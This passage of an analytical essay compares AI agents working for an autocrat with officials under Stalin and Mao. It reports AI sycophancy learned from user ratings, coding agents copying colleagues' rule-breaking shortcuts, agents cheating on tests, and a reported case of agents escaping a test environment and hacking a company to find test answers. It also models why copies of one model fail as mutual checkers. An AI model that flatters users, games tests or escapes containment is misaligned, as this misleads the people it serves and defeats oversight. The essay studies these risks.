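*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Developers often train models on people's ratings of their answers, and *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found that raters sometimes chose a well-written answer that agreed with the user over an accurate one. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because it flattered users, and said the company had given too much weight to short-term feedback.

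Sycophancy was still a problem in late 2026. Gemini 4 Hydrogen scored 17.0 per cent on the sycophancy test in Gray Swan's tracker (lower is better). Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 incidents that users reported on public sites, and an AI classifier labelled 328 (9 per cent) as sycophancy. Nobody has verified the reports, and they may undercount sycophancy in particular, because users notice lost files but may never find out that a pleasing answer was wrong.

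Stalin left plenty of feedback of this kind, from "Very good!" on a report about supposed Polish spies to an obscenity on the warning of June 1941. His officials learned from such comments what to send him. An AI system trained on the same comments would learn much the same thing, without fear. It might even learn faster, since it could take in every comment he wrote, while an official saw only a few.

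A ruler could avoid this by keeping his own reactions out of the training and having the agents graded on whether their reports turned out to be true. He would have to accept that he would keep getting reports he disliked.

### Teams of agents

AI agents that work together can copy one another's rule-breaking. Newsroom America reported in November 2026 on Harvard-affiliated research in which 94 per cent of coding agents broke the rules after seeing a colleague's accepted shortcut, compared with 4 per cent of agents that had seen only legitimate work. The race to report record yields in 1958 spread in much the same way, but county officials risked looking lazy if they didn't join in. The agents faced no such risk and may have taken the accepted shortcut as evidence of what the user allowed.

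Agents can also break rules together. In July 2026, according to InternetUA, a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

Both cases suggest that a ruler could have trouble with copies of an AI even if their aims don't conflict, because agents that share an aim can still copy one another's shortcuts or pursue the aim in a way that nobody wanted.

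### Copies that make the same mistake

A ruler could ask several agents to check each report, but this helps much less if they are copies of one model. Suppose a fraction $r$ of errors are of a kind that every copy misses, and each copy misses any other error with probability $q$, independently of the rest. The chance that all $n$ copies miss an error is

$$r+(1-r)\,q^n$$

If $r$ is 2 per cent and $q$ is 10 per cent, one checker misses about 12 per cent of errors and five checkers miss just over 2 per cent. Another hundred copies would hardly help, because they would all miss the same 2 per cent. These numbers are invented, and the true value of $r$ for a given model is hard to know in advance. Epoch's finding that models prefer their own output suggests that $r$ isn't zero.

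Officials sometimes caught each other's mistakes because they differed. Luo Ronghuan talked Lin Biao out of turning back from Jinzhou, whereas a copy of Lin might have shared his doubts.

A ruler could get some of this variety by using models from different companies. But in Gray Swan's test, the seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, so a ruler who chose only agents with low cheating rates would have just two suppliers. Models from different companies may also share errors if they learned from similar text.

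Copies do have one large advantage over officials. A developer can run a model through the same case hundreds of times, change one detail and see whether the answer changes. Fixing a fault then improves every copy at once. Stalin could not have tested a provincial secretary that way, and when he replaced one, he learned little about how the next would behave.

### From company work to government

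These results come mostly from software, research and office work. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark meant to cover the most valuable uses of AI, with 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, finance and law. The researchers deliberately left out government because they wanted the fields where the newest models would matter most.

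Agents could do worse at government work than at programming. A programmer can run a test in seconds, but the effects of a grain quota may take a year to appear, and by then several other things have changed. METR's results suggest that agents are weakest where success is hard to check. The stakes in government are also higher. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, quotes the view that cheating on small tasks is a warning about large ones. That worry is reasonable, though a developer might train and supervise an agent more carefully for important work.

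The tests might also underrate the agents. Epoch compared them with its own staff, who are skilled and want the work to succeed. A dictator's subordinates are often worse. The three people who sorted requests for trucks in 1933 would surely also have failed Epoch's standard, and an agent that met 65 per cent of it might have served the applicants better.

The tests also differ from Stalin's and Mao's governments in who judged the work, and this difference is harder to allow for. METR, Epoch and Gray Swan compared the agents' work with standards they had good reason to think correct. In the autumn of 1959, Mao would have rated an honest report on the harvest poorly. A developer who tuned an agent to satisfy him would have made it less honest and recorded the change as an improvement.
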